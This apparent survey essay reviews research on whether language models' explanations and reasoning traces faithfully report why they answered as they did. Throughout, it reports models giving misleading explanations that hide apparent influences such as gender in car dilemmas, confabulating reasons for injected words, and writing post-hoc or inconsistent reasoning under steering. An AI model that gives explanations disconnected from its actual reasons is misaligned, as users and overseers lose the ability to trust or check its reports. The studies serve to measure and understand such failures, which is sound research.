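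In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared explanations that models wrote after answering with step-by-step reasoning from before the answer. They tested three small open models on 1,204 pairs of questions about encyclopedia passages, with GPT-5-mini predicting the models' answers. The explanations raised its accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 points, while the earlier reasoning raised it by 18.4 to 24 points. Much of that larger gain had little to do with the particular model, since Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 for the other models' answers. In one printed example, the reasoning states that the passage never mentions the office that the follow-up question asks about, so a predictor learns more from it about the passage than about the model.

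The figure for later explanations may be modest partly because Hong and Roth asked for a concise justification. Mayne and colleagues asked for a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors. With the Qwen 3 models, they found that these explanations helped predictors more than the raw reasoning traces did, although the traces were over five times as long. A trace is a record of one attempt at the question, including false starts, whereas in an explanation the model can state the criteria directly. The later text may be the better source for learning a model's habits.

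### When the explanation misleads everyone

For 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The label is slightly harsh, since the count includes cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

In one of the car dilemmas, the brakes have failed. Going straight will kill four men, and swerving will kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that going straight would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation for going straight and also chose to swerve after the swap.

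In both versions, the models chose the outcome in which the men died. This shows that the rule against swerving did not determine these choices, though one pair of questions can't establish a general preference for saving women. If gender determined the choices, the example is also a problem for the reconstruction reading, because both models could have reported the relevant habit and neither did. Developers train models not to discriminate, which could lead a model to leave gender out of its explanation.

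But this kind of concealment doesn't seem to account for most of the misleading explanations. In the income data, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

### Preferences with known weights

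Predictors can do well for many reasons, so it helps to have cases in which researchers know the preferences in advance. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such cases by training preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes. Macbeth might care a lot about ceiling height and prefer low ceilings. The correct choice was always the option with the higher weighted sum:

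score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is an option's rating on one attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. The models trained on 50 choices by each character and were never given the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights they had learned. In separate conversations, they told the models to imagine making such a decision and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

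The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Before the training, the models' reported weights correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people want in a condo can't explain the result. Memory of a choice can't explain it either, because the conversations in which the models reported weights contained no choices.

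This is good evidence that a model can describe its dispositions without access to any run in which it acted on them. The descriptions were rough, though. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights. A second round of training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75. It also improved the models' reports about preferences they hadn't been trained to have, raising the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71.

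Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. When a model was trained to choose as Macbeth would, it may also have learned to describe Macbeth's tastes. Either way, the reports are informative for someone who only wants to know the model's preferences.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or software products and, at the same time, name the attribute that mattered most. They tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, and each was better than the other on at least one.

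From several thousand choices by each setup in each domain, Freedman and Toni estimated how much every attribute counted:

log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on an attribute, and each b is that attribute's estimated weight. The driver is the attribute whose product b × d contributes most to the predicted choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.9, and A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Safety is then the driver, because its product is 1.8 and efficacy's is 1.2, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

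This simple model correctly predicted 80.4 percent of choices on new problems, so the choices followed a pattern. The attribute that the models named matched the driver only 61 percent of the time. Some mismatches occurred when two attributes were nearly tied. The mismatch rate was 42 percent in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11 percent in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

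Freedman and Toni also tested 314 cases in which the attribute a model named as its reason differed from the estimated driver of its choice. They deleted one attribute from the question and asked again. Deleting the estimated driver changed the choice 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the attribute the model had named. The named attributes often affected the choice, but an outsider with a record of past choices could often identify a more influential one.

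Freedman and Toni also put the same problems to the same models in fresh conversations, asking only how decisive each difference was. The top-scoring attribute matched the estimated driver 61.3 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate for reasons that the models gave along with their choices. Having just made the choice seems to have given the models no advantage in explaining it, as one would expect if they worked out the reason from the problem each time. But the estimated driver summarizes a model's habits over many runs. If a model had correctly reported that something unusual decided a particular choice, the comparison would have counted the report as a mismatch.

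### Self-knowledge or similarity to oneself

The comparison between a model and an outsider goes back to *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and trained a second model, on the same kind of data, to predict the first. If the first model could use only the information about itself in the training examples, the two should do equally well. The self-predicting model did better in every pairing they tried, including pairings of Llama 70B and GPT-4o in which each took a turn as the model being predicted. They took this as evidence of privileged access.

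A model can predict its own answer by computing the answer and then reporting some feature of it. Plunkett and colleagues call this self-simulation and point out that it reveals what a model would do but not why. Knowing why seems to be harder. According to Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), when Laine and colleagues asked models which of two decision rules they would use in situations where either could apply, all the models they tested did only slightly better than chance.

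The most serious objection to Binder and colleagues' conclusion is that a model may predict itself well only because no other model is as similar to it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and colleagues (2025) measured similarity in two ways. The first was how closely two models were related, ranging from the same model, to copies trained from different random seeds and models in the same family, to unrelated models. The second was how closely direct measurements of the two models agreed on the same items. They found that similar models predict each other better, and that a model has no further advantage in predicting itself after accounting for similarity.

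Later results leave the matter unsettled. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a model learned to explain its own internal computations better than other models did, including more capable ones, and that explainers did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behavior in a test that closely resembles a user's follow-up question. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed what it did. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the results of such edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. The model trained on data about the other did as well as the one trained on data about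 itself. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

Much of this dispute doesn't affect the reconstruction reading. Reconstruction works because the model that explains resembles the model that answered, and when both have the same weights the resemblance could hardly be closer. If similarity accounts for the whole advantage, the model needs neither access to its own workings nor anything left over from the original run. The objection does weaken the claim that a model's success in explaining itself shows that it is looking back at what it did. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge, in an online summary of their paper, that the advantage they found could come from introspection or, more simply, from what models learn about themselves during training.

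### From the disposition to the occasion

The evidence so far is about what models tend to do. A user who asks "Why did you say that?" is asking about one occasion, and an accurate account of what the model tends to do can still be wrong about that occasion.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the traveler's model recommends the station in 100 runs, and that its notes turn on the key desk in 70 of them and on price in 30. The service then deletes the notes. A model that always names the key desk will be right about 70 runs. A model whose explanations mirror its habits exactly, naming the key desk 70 percent of the time and price 30 percent, will be right less often, because its explanations fall at random across the runs: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. No strategy can beat the share of the commonest cause:

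best possible accuracy = the largest value of P(cause | question, answer)

If the key desk decides 99 runs in 100, this limit hardly matters, and a reader can safely infer the cause of a particular run from the general habit. When two causes are about equally common, even complete self-knowledge about habits identifies the cause of a particular run little better than a coin toss.

Chance can also enter when the model answers. The model might give the station a probability of 55 percent and the harbor 45 percent, and the software might then draw the station. The station's merits explain why it was slightly favored, but only the draw explains why the traveler got that answer. If the software had drawn the harbor, the model would presumably have explained the merits of a harbor view, and that would also have been a fair account of what it gives weight to.

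Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this kind of randomness affected their results by asking two models the same questions many times. A predictor that always gave the model's most common answer would have achieved a normalized gain of 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35 percent for both, so most of the shortfall came from something other than chance. These ceilings account only for variation in the answers, and a model can give the same answer every time for different reasons.

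If two options were nearly tied, an honest account of the choice would include that fact. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 did explain that it had picked a case "arbitrarily". Mayne and colleagues note that their method can't check such a statement, because that would require asking the model the same question repeatedly to see whether its choice varies.

A passing cue in the question can also decide an answer. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma stated that the function, given 10 and 2, returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the arithmetic in the code gives 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Gemma had followed the range implied by the names instead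 of the arithmetic.

If Gemma explained its answer by describing how it usually reads code, it might well say that it had worked through the arithmetic, which could be true of most of its answers about code but false of this one. The misleading names, unlike a random draw, are still in the conversation when the user asks for reasons. Gemma could in principle notice them, but it could just as easily be misled again and defend the wrong range.

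Other cases from Karvonen and colleagues show how hard it is to tell a habit from a cue in the prompt by looking at a single answer. One model, asked to convert a program to MATLAB, replaced the user's data with a sine wave. This was a habit that appeared with other MATLAB requests but never with R or JavaScript. In another case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. The researchers found both causes by editing the prompts and running the models again.

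Hao and colleagues' planted reasons are an extreme case of the same problem. An account of the models' usual habits would explain why Einstein belongs on a list of great scientists, but not why he was missing.

How much this matters depends on how the reader will use the explanation. A traveler planning the next trip can benefit from a good account of the model's habits, even if it doesn't fit the last recommendation. But someone whose loan application a model rejected wants to know what decided that application. If the model's habits leave two likely causes, a reconstruction can't show which one it was. An explanation can show that only if something from the original run has survived and the model uses it.

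## The case that the new text gives a view of the original process

The text a model wrote and the internal states it computed can both survive from the run that produced an answer. If the notes are still in the sequence, the traveler's model can reread the line about the key desk and report it. This is direct access, but anyone else who could see the notes could do the same. Qwen3-235B probably reread its trace in this way when it named the reasons Hao and colleagues had planted there.

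The internal states may hold things that the notes leave out, such as a comparison between $90 and $110, and other readers can't see them. If a model could consult these states and describe them correctly, its explanation could reveal something about the answer that no rereading of the conversation would. (A second copy of the model, given the whole transcript, could consult the same states.)

Access of this kind is hard to demonstrate. In normal use, a model's states differ only when the text differs, so a correct report could come from either. Researchers therefore change the states and leave the text alone. If

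P(report | text, states A) ≠ P(report | text, states B)

then the report depends on something that is not on the page.

### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, ran such an experiment on several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The experiment uses a prefill, which is text that someone else puts in the model's turn.

1. Lindsey shows the model a sentence and asks for the word that comes to mind.
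2. Before the model can reply, he fills in its turn with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. He asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually disowns the word.
4. He repeats the conversation with the same text, but adds the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it processes the sentence, before the word appears. The model now claims more often that it meant to say "bread".

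Adding a pattern this way is called concept injection. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words.

He tried 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. Injecting the pattern for another word did not make the model accept "bread" to the same extent, so the effect depended on the pattern matching the word. Injecting the right pattern only at the follow-up question did not have a similar effect, though it should have if the pattern simply made the model more agreeable about bread. The timing suggests that whether the model accepts the word depends partly on what its states held before the word appeared.

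This is the best evidence that a model's later account of itself can depend on earlier internal states. The text on the page was the same in every condition, so an outside reader would have had no reason to change the verdict.

After accepting the word, the model gave an invented reason for it, which is less encouraging. In one of Lindsey's two printed examples, the reason was plausible and the model gave it with confidence. In the other, the "bread" example, the reason was so strained that the model backed away from it. Both reasons were false, since the concept was in the model's activations only because Lindsey had put it there.

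In a single reply, the model can therefore draw on access to what it had represented and still confabulate about why, which is what the traveler asked. The accuracy of the first part is not evidence for the second.

### Four criteria and a harder test

Lindsey sets four criteria for a report that demonstrates introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state is true.
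- **Grounding.** The description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a language model because training taught it the phrase is accurate but not grounded.
- **Internality.** The dependence does not run through the model's own written output. A model that notices its odd replies and infers that something is wrong fails this criterion.
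- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state before saying so. If researchers push a model toward the word "love", it may complete the sentence "I am thinking about love" without having registered anything about its own thoughts.

Lindsey says his experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last of these. Internality is a stricter standard than the traveler needs. A model that repeats the key-desk problem from its notes isn't introspecting by that standard, but it may still give the traveler the right reason.

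In a separate experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the injected word, so that it could not have inferred the answer from its own reply. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

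A "yes" from this model is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is weak evidence against one, because the model misses 80 percent of injections. If the chance of an injection was 50 percent beforehand, a "no" lowers it only to about 44 percent. In one of the misses, the injected concept still affected the model's words. With "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

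The model also did much worse when the prompt didn't describe the experiment. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. People who ask a model for its reasons don't usually tell it first which internal states to check.

### States left by an earlier turn

In the injected-thought experiment, the injection continued while the model was answering, but an explanation requested later would have to draw on states from an earlier turn. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Latent Introspection* with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They injected a concept while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. They then stopped the injection, kept the cached activations from that exchange, and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept.

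With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could draw on its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of nine listed concepts they had injected. They measured success by mutual information, which is how much the model's choice reveals about the injected concept. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would yield log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and the best prompt yielded 1.66 bits. The model identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but never "cats" or "bread".

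These identification figures come from a layer just before the end of the network, not from the model's replies. The signal weakened sharply in the last few layers, so a model may carry information about an earlier state without that information having much effect on what it says.

The results also depended heavily on wording. Falsely telling the model that researchers had retrained it toward a concept worked about as well as telling it the truth. A vague question preceded by meaningless filler text produced the highest accuracy, 84 percent. With Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. Injection also shifted answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so general uncertainty may explain part of the effect.

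*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports related evidence found without using artificial concept patterns. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." Over 50 attempts, the model's choices clustered heavily on one topic, which suggests that it had largely settled on a topic before writing its first word. The researchers sometimes prefilled the start of its answer with words such as "Haggis is", then asked it whether someone had done so.

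The researchers then replaced the cached activations at the user's words with those from a different request, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting," leaving the conversation's text unchanged. In the five subject areas where the model reliably caught short prefills, it had given the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 56 to 99 percent. After the swap, this fell below 1 percent in four areas and to 16 percent in the fifth. The reverse swap could make the model give the verdict "prefilled" on an answer it had written freely. Both swaps worked even when made after the answer was complete, so the model must have used the earlier activations when giving its verdict.

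G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the answer and a stored intention. But the swapped activations also carry the request itself. If the model's internal version of the conversation contains a request for haggis, that could lead the model to accept "Haggis is" as its own answer, whether or not it uses anything like an intention. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on activations at the user's words, but it is harder to tell which part of their content matters.

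When the traveler's app deletes the notes, the activations from the traveler's message don't change, because the message comes before the notes. Those activations might include an early leaning toward the station. But they are identical in every run that begins with that message, so they can't show whether the choice in this run's notes depended on the key desk or on price. To tell, the model would need the notes themselves or activations computed after them.

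### What models recognize as their own

If models routinely checked their words against earlier states, they should be good at spotting text someone else wrote for them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study involving the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way through seven rewordings. They then inserted text favoring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written all the text.

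Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged untouched text. With the most helpful prompting, it caught 95 percent of the insertions in its reasoning. It almost never mentioned the insertions when the researchers only asked it to continue a conversation.

Recognizing foreign text and resisting it often didn't occur together. When the insertion was in an earlier turn, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28 percent of cases while still claiming the inserted text as its own. When the insertion was at the start of the answer, it denied writing the text but followed it anyway, also in 28 percent of cases. So a model can return to its usual preference without being able to report that anything was wrong, and a correct report doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it.

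Much of the recognition seems to rely on features of the text itself. Wang and colleagues found that Claude models caught far more insertions in their reasoning after another model had rephrased them, and that detection fell when the inserted text imitated the model's own style. In one set of transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags as a clue. On software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. A well-informed outsider could also judge authorship by style or success, and a model that does so would presumably accept a convincing imitation.

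Models also respond to their own text in ways that they may not be able to report. G. and Lindsey measured how widely models spread their probabilities over possible next tokens. Each of the five models they compared was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading another model's, and the difference depended on training that came after the models had first learned to predict text. The researchers traced part of this to an internal signal for how surprising the latest token was. Yet when they swapped only the activation patterns that track surprise and uncertainty, the model's answer about prefills did not change, which indicates that it was using a different signal to answer the question.

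### Noticing that something is unusual

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) relays an argument in favor of the injected-thought test. The argument is that the pattern for "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of an injection, so a model injected with that pattern might talk about bread, but it needs a further step to conclude that someone has tampered with it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this step could be very simple. In Lindsey's design, the trials with altered activations are exactly the trials in which something is unusual, so a model that detects only that something is unusual would get the same score. They added trials in which the user's message told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they did not alter its activations.

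Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced the pattern Lindsey found in Claude, detecting a fair number of injections and raising few false alarms. Both also labeled many of the new trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added prompt manipulation as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The models seemed to detect that something was odd but not where it came from.

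Singh and colleagues also object that even a correct answer would not show that a model represents its own states as such. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an internal quantity grew too large could reliably detect injections without monitoring anything in the sense they require.

Their results weaken the injected-thought test considerably, at least for open models. They could not run it on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations. The results weaken the prefill experiment less. A general sense that something is unusual should make a model less likely to claim the word "bread" as its own, but injecting the matching pattern made Claude more likely to do so. The pattern for an unrelated word should have been just as unusual, but it did not have the same effect.

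The objection about representing one's own states applies here too, because Claude might be matching a word against an earlier prediction without representing that prediction as its intention. But if this simple match reliably shows what the model was about to output, a reader can use the report whether or not it meets a philosopher's definition of introspection.

Whether models can identify what is in their states matters more for explanations. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of usable replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. It named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, its mistakes should have been related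 to it, but most were this one stock answer.

Lederman and Mahowald also doubt that naming the right concept shows recognition. Injecting a concept makes the model more likely to mention it even if the model doesn't recognize it, so the correct name may come from the injection rather than from the model examining its own state. They raise the same objection to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results, where the earlier states still carried the concept after the injection had stopped. To establish that a model has identified a concept, researchers would have to separate recognition from the increased tendency to mention the concept, as Lindsey partly did by asking the model whether a word already in the text was its own.

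### Doing better than an outsider

How much a model must know about itself to count as introspecting depends on how introspection is defined. Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" standard, under which an accurate report counts as introspection if the state it describes helped cause the report. In the paper's main example, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly judged its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens.

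Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which someone takes a sleeping person's temperature. If the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and reports a fever, the report is accurate and the fever helped cause it, but nobody would call this introspection. For a model to introspect, they require that its way of getting the information be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

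Researchers tested four GPT and Gemini models. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always classified their temperature as high, and when asked for a "factual" one, they classified it as low, regardless of the actual setting. They also classified their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same sentence.

Temperature is unusually hard for a model to report, though. The software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model's activations reflect the setting only through the tokens the software picks. A model could fail at this and still correctly report a price comparison that its own layers had made. Song and colleagues' standard is more useful than their example. In the traveler's case, it requires the model's explanation to be more accurate than what another capable model could infer from the same conversation with no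 more computation.

Several apparent successes fail a test of this kind. Singh and colleagues reexamined studies in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, did something similar for control of internal states. They had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score that secretly depended on their activations. With no clues in the text to exploit, the models showed no reliable control. (Failing to steer a state does not prove that a model can't report it.)

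### When the question changes the state

Asking about a state can also affect what the model reports. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied eight open models over 100 ten-turn conversations each. At each turn, they asked the model to rate its state, such as how happy it was from 0 to 9. They compared these ratings with scores from probes they built, which score activations along a direction such as sad to happy.

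The question moved the probe score a median of 3.1 standard deviations from what it would have been at the start of the next ordinary reply. A neutral question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far. In the cases where ratings and scores were clearly positively related, scores from before the question accounted for 2 percent of the variation in the ratings, while scores from after it accounted for 13.6 percent, so the ratings reflected the model's state after the question more than its state before.

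A new question can't alter activations already computed, and the model can still use them when generating later tokens. But Martorell and Bianchi found that the models made little use of them. Something similar could happen when the traveler asks "Why did you say that?" The question brings up justification, and the model may describe the considerations that are prominent at that moment, even though an accurate record of the earlier ones is still available to it.

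Their study concerned moods, and they asked for a single digit. A user who asks about a specific decision gives the model more to search for, so the effect on explanations could be smaller, but nobody can assume it is zero.

### From a word to a reason

Almost everything so far concerns whether a state contained a concept, but the traveler needs to know whether the concept affected the answer. The price and the key desk are both in the traveler's message, so the model almost certainly represents both in every run. "I was thinking about price" could therefore be accurate every time without showing what decided the answer.

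A reason is also more complicated than a concept. The key-desk problem is a relation between two facts, the closing time and the arrival time. Lindsey says future experiments should test statements of this kind, as well as preferences. The one well-studied case of a multi-step internal process is discouraging, because Claude said it did an addition by carrying the 1, while Anthropic's researchers had traced two parallel paths.

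To test whether a model has access to the causes of its answer, researchers would have to change how much a consideration influences the answer without changing the text. In the apartment example, they could look for the internal path through which the price difference makes "station" more likely, and weaken it in half the runs. They would keep only the runs that still answered "station" and check that price mattered less in the altered ones. Then they would restore the path, keep the cached activations from the altered run, and ask the model for its reasons.

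If the model mentions price less often after the altered runs, its explanation depends on what happened in the original process. Neither a rationalization nor a reconstruction from the text and the restored weights would differ between the two groups. This experiment would also need Lindsey's controls: an equally large change that does not affect the choice, and the same change made only after the answer. Without these, mentions of price might drop only because the researchers had made the model less inclined to talk about money.

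Passing this test would still not be enough, because a model might respond to tampering but not to its natural states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why researchers need to test both. The researchers trained small models to report internal quantities, such as the activation of a single artificial neuron. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the true values on new text. But when the researchers changed a value directly, the reports often did not change to match, especially for values in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other clues, which the researchers call causal bypass.

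The researchers largely fixed this by replacing the values at random during training and rewarding the models for reporting the replacements. The models then did better on altered values and somewhat better on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training, although training on more of them helped. If ordinary self-reports are as narrow as this, a model's ability to recognize that it had "bread" in mind is little evidence that it can tell that its apartment recommendation depended on a closed key desk and not on $20 a night.

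## Whether the written reasoning was the original process

A model that still has its notes can answer the traveler by repeating them, but even a perfect restatement explains the recommendation no better than the notes do. If the price difference had determined the recommendation before the model wrote anything, the traveler would get an accurate report of notes that had little to do with the recommendation.

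### Two links that can fail separately

A restated reason is connected to the original process through the trace. The connection holds if the trace includes whatever determined the answer and the later text keeps what the trace contained.

Suppose the key desk decided the recommendation and the notes record this, but the model later cites price. The notes are accurate, but the later explanation doesn't match them, as mostly happened when Hao and colleagues planted reasons that changed models' answers. Now suppose price decided the recommendation, but the notes discuss only the key desk and the model later repeats them exactly. Here the notes themselves are inaccurate, and comparing the explanation with them would not reveal the error.

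The explanation can be right even if both links fail. For example, the price could determine the answer, the notes could omit the price, and the model could cite it later because it is the obvious reason to give.

When the later text depends on the original run only through the trace, careful restating can't make up for a poor trace. In terms of mutual information, with the question and answer held fixed:

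I(cause; later text) ≤ I(cause; trace)

A regenerated justification can give no more information about the original cause than the trace does, unless the model also uses something else from the run, such as cached activations. There is little evidence so far that models can use such information to identify their original reasons.

A model's answer can depend on its reasoning trace even when the trace doesn't accurately describe how the model reached the answer, so researchers have to test for both dependence and accuracy. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for dependence by cutting the trace off after each sentence and asking for the answer. If the answer stops changing before the end of the trace, the remaining reasoning is post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled. The paper points out that post-hoc reasoning can still be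 faithful, because a model might settle on an answer for some reason and then accurately report that reason.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's answer in its activations at the last token before its reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement about sports is plausible, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of some objects.

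They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = mean activation before "yes" − mean activation before "no"

They then scored new questions by how closely the activations pointed in the direction w. They measured success by the probability that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. This probability was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and social questions, and between 0.808 and 0.961 on sports. The answer was hardest to predict in advance on the ordering questions, where the probability was only 0.688 to 0.878 and written reasoning improved accuracy most.

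A probe like this might succeed by detecting the correct answer, which the models usually gave, even if their answer was not yet fixed. Cox and colleagues therefore added multiples of w to the activations while the models wrote, to push the models toward the opposite answer. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

The reasoning given with the flipped answers was usually bad. On a sports question, a model pushed toward "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, a language model acting as judge found 47 with false premises that supported the conclusion and 40 with true premises that did not. Another 108 had both faults.

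Some of these flips may not involve an earlier decision. Cox and colleagues steered the models at every token, including those of the final answer, so the steering may sometimes have simply forced that answer. The early answer could also change. When they substituted mistaken reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, although the models rarely changed those answers when the reasoning was simply removed. The probe seems to detect a strong initial leaning that the model usually keeps but that contrary text can override.

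The results were also weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, the one model trained to reason before answering. The probes did well only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with reasoning models in *Therefore I am. I Think*, which studied decisions about whether to call an outside tool. They could sometimes read the decision before the first token of reasoning. Steering changed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the trace often justified the new choice. Deciding whether to use a tool may need little writing, which would make it more like the anachronism questions than the ordering ones.

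### Contradictory answers, each with an argument

A model's traces can conflict with each other even when nobody has altered its activations. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of factual questions of the form "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", with each question in a separate conversation. The correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

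One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the printed example it correctly reasoned that the two are in different hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200. This time it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. A summary of either argument would be clear, but it would not show that the model applied a different standard when the names were swapped.

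Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned toward "yes" or "no" on that type of question, and its errors matched that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
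| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

These figures are for models from 2025 and earlier. The test detects only one kind of hidden influence, a lean toward "yes" or "no", so a low rate doesn't mean that nearly all of a model's traces are faithful. The lowest figure in the table is partly due to Claude declining to give a clear answer. With 1,024 thinking tokens, it did so at least once on 27.1 percent of the questions, compared with 6.5 percent with 64,000.

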